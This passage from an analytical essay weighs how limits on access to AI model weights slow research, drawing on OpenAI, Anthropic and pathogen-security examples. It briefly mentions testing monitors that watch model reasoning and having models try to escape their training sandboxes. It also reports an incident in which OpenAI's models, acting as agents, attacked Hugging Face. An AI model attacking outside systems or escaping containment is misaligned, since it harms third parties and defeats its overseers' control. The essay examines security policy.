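Approval delays add up when each step depends on the last. An engineer trying to find where a fault began might have to open six saved versions of a model in turn, with each result determining which one to open next. If each approval takes 15 minutes, the waits add an hour and a half, and if each takes four hours, they add three working days. A single approval for two hours of access would avoid the repeated waits, but the approver would then know less about what the engineer was going to do.

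A 15-minute wait would not be unusual for these engineers. *Reflections on OpenAI* reports that automated tests of new code at the company could take about 30 minutes. An engineer who requested access while such a test was running might lose no time.

The loss from abandoned experiments is much harder to estimate. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes a company where a few people started a project without asking permission, and a team formed around it if it showed promise. Three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were circulating before the company decided to launch one, and the team then built the product in seven weeks. Researchers who had to justify each idea in advance might never try the more unusual ones.

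Limits on weight access would have affected only part of that work. A prototype can usually send questions to a model without access to its weights, but the Codex team also fine-tuned a model, which requires some kind of access. The engineer adds that most research ideas begin as small experiments, and small models often need little protection.

Still, a small deterrent could matter. If the 100 researchers would otherwise run 500 experiments a week and the rules discourage one in 20, they lose 1,300 experiments a year. If one experiment in a thousand leads to something important, that is about one important result a year. The loss wouldn't appear in the approval log, because nobody made the requests. To detect it, a developer would have to ask researchers what they had decided not to try.

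### Closed projects

OpenAI restricted information as well as files. While it was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees could discuss the project only with colleagues cleared for it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company called this practice "tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that tenting made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The same person said OpenAI later began giving people access only to what they needed.

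The report relied on unnamed people and gave no figure for the delay. If those people are right, part of the problem was that the early permissions were too broad or too narrow, which the company could fix without opening the projects to everyone. Complaints from the first few months of a new rule may therefore overstate how much it slows research in the long run.

Secrecy can also lead teams to repeat each other's work. *Reflections on OpenAI* describes about half a dozen software libraries for tasks such as managing queues, and says unrelated teams often arrived at similar ideas, but it attributes the duplicated code to teams making their own decisions without central planning. A developer can avoid some of this repetition by restricting the weights more tightly than the discussion of results, although results can themselves reveal valuable methods.

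Stricter rules could make hiring harder. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a relatively open research culture, partly to attract staff, according to The Indian Express. Many AI researchers come from universities, where people discuss their work freely. Some might plausibly choose an employer with fewer restrictions, but no developer appears to have published figures on how many candidates or employees it has lost this way. Weak security can also hurt morale, especially among employees who have warned about it and think managers ignored them.

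### Safety research on a deadline

Outsiders can't do some safety research on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing during training how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems in which it trains them. Interpretability researchers need a model's internal numerical values, and researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave need to change its weights.

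A delay in getting access can harm safety research more than product research, because a product team can often finish its work later. Suppose a safety team has 20 working days between the end of training and the planned release, and getting access takes three of them. If the release date doesn't move, the team loses 15 percent of its testing time.

If the group that trained the model also decides who can join the project, it can hold up safety researchers whose findings might delay the release. To reduce this risk, the developer could approve the safety team's access before training ends and let the team appeal a refusal to someone outside the product group.

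Exempting safety researchers from the limits would be risky, though, because a recruiter can approach them as easily as anyone else. A capped server would give them quick access without letting them copy the model. They would also need permission to use it without first having a specific experiment in mind.

### What insiders say about speed

Five people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that concerns about security at OpenAI predated ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees raised them with top managers and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the danger of Chinese infiltration. He showed it to some board members after an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4.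 OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* described a more direct conflict between security and testing speed. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security protocols.

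Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Another told The New York Times that the company takes security reports seriously.

Many of these people have a stake in the matter. The employees who gave the warnings look better if the company ignored good advice, and OpenAI has a reputation to protect before a possible stock market listing. Their accounts are still reasonable evidence that some executives saw security as a threat to the schedule, but they don't show how much time the proposed measures would have taken, and most of the warnings weren't about access to weights.

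Anthropic is more optimistic. In 2023 it acknowledged that security can sometimes interfere with productivity but thought there were "creative ways" to limit the effect. Two years later, it reported that its stricter code reviews had not significantly slowed its engineers. It didn't say whether requiring a second person to approve access to the weights had slowed its researchers, and it, too, has an interest in saying that its controls cause little disruption.

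After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some of its new safety rules delayed work. In August its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In November OpenAI wrote that its requirements slowed the release of models. These admissions are more credible than a claim that security has no drawbacks, because they are awkward for a company under competitive pressure. But they concern training and release, and the company has published nothing similar about access to weights.

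Building the controls also takes people away from other work. One person told Reuters that in August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. That is much more than the 3.75 percent of time that requests take up in the example, although the engineers were presumably fixing many things besides access.

### Before and after, in another field

In biology, the United States tightened its rules on research with dangerous pathogens after 2001. *Pathogen Security* reports an analysis of how many papers scientists produced for each $1 million of funding before and after 2002. The number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

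Anthrax papers therefore became almost six times as expensive and Ebola papers more than twice as expensive, while papers on the unregulated bacterium became about 50% more expensive. If the increase for the unregulated bacterium reflects changes that affected all three, the cost of a paper relative to that bacterium still rose almost fourfold for anthrax and by about half for Ebola.

The rules may not have caused the whole difference. Funding for the regulated pathogens rose sharply at the same time, and the total number of papers went up. The analysis didn't consider whether scientists had turned to more expensive kinds of research. An AI developer can also let researchers study weights through software, which a laboratory can't do with a live pathogen. The comparison group is still useful, because without the unregulated bacterium, someone might have blamed the rules for the entire increase.

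An AI developer could get better evidence with little extra work by introducing a new approval rule in half its teams, chosen at random, and in the other half three months later. The approval system already records how long researchers wait, so the developer would need to add only a count of completed experiments and a short survey about abandoned ones.

### Does restraint help competitors?

DePue argues that a developer that slows down alone will fall behind, whatever its leaders think about security. A single theft could also end the developer's lead, so whether to limit access depends on how much the limits slow research and how much they reduce the chance of theft.

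Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of a rival, and a theft would erase that lead. Losing 3.75 percent of research time sets the developer back about two weeks a year, so the limits are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than about five percentage points. If, as assumed earlier, one authorized person in a thousand is compromised each year, cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 20 reduces the chance by 16 points. If only one in ten thousand is compromised, the cut reduces it by less than two points, and the limits lose more time than they save.

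Better tools can change that result. With both the permitted interface and pre-approval, the researchers lose only 44 hours a week in total, or just under three working days each per year if the loss is spread evenly. To be worthwhile, the limits then need to reduce the chance of theft by only about 1.5 percentage points, which they would do even under the more optimistic assumption about employees.

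This calculation favors the limits in some ways. A thief gets one model but not the team that will build the next one, so the developer might keep part of its lead. A slowdown helps every rival, while a theft may help only one. The count of lost hours also omits abandoned experiments, which could matter more than the time spent waiting.

The calculation also includes only the developer's own losses. The developer bears nearly all the losses from slower research, but most of the harm would fall on other people if someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals or make a weapon. A developer that considered only its own interests would therefore choose looser limits than the public would want, even if it estimated every risk correctly. Rules that applied to all developers would weaken the competitive objection, because every company's researchers would have to wait for approval, but rivals in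 countries without such rules would still gain an advantage.
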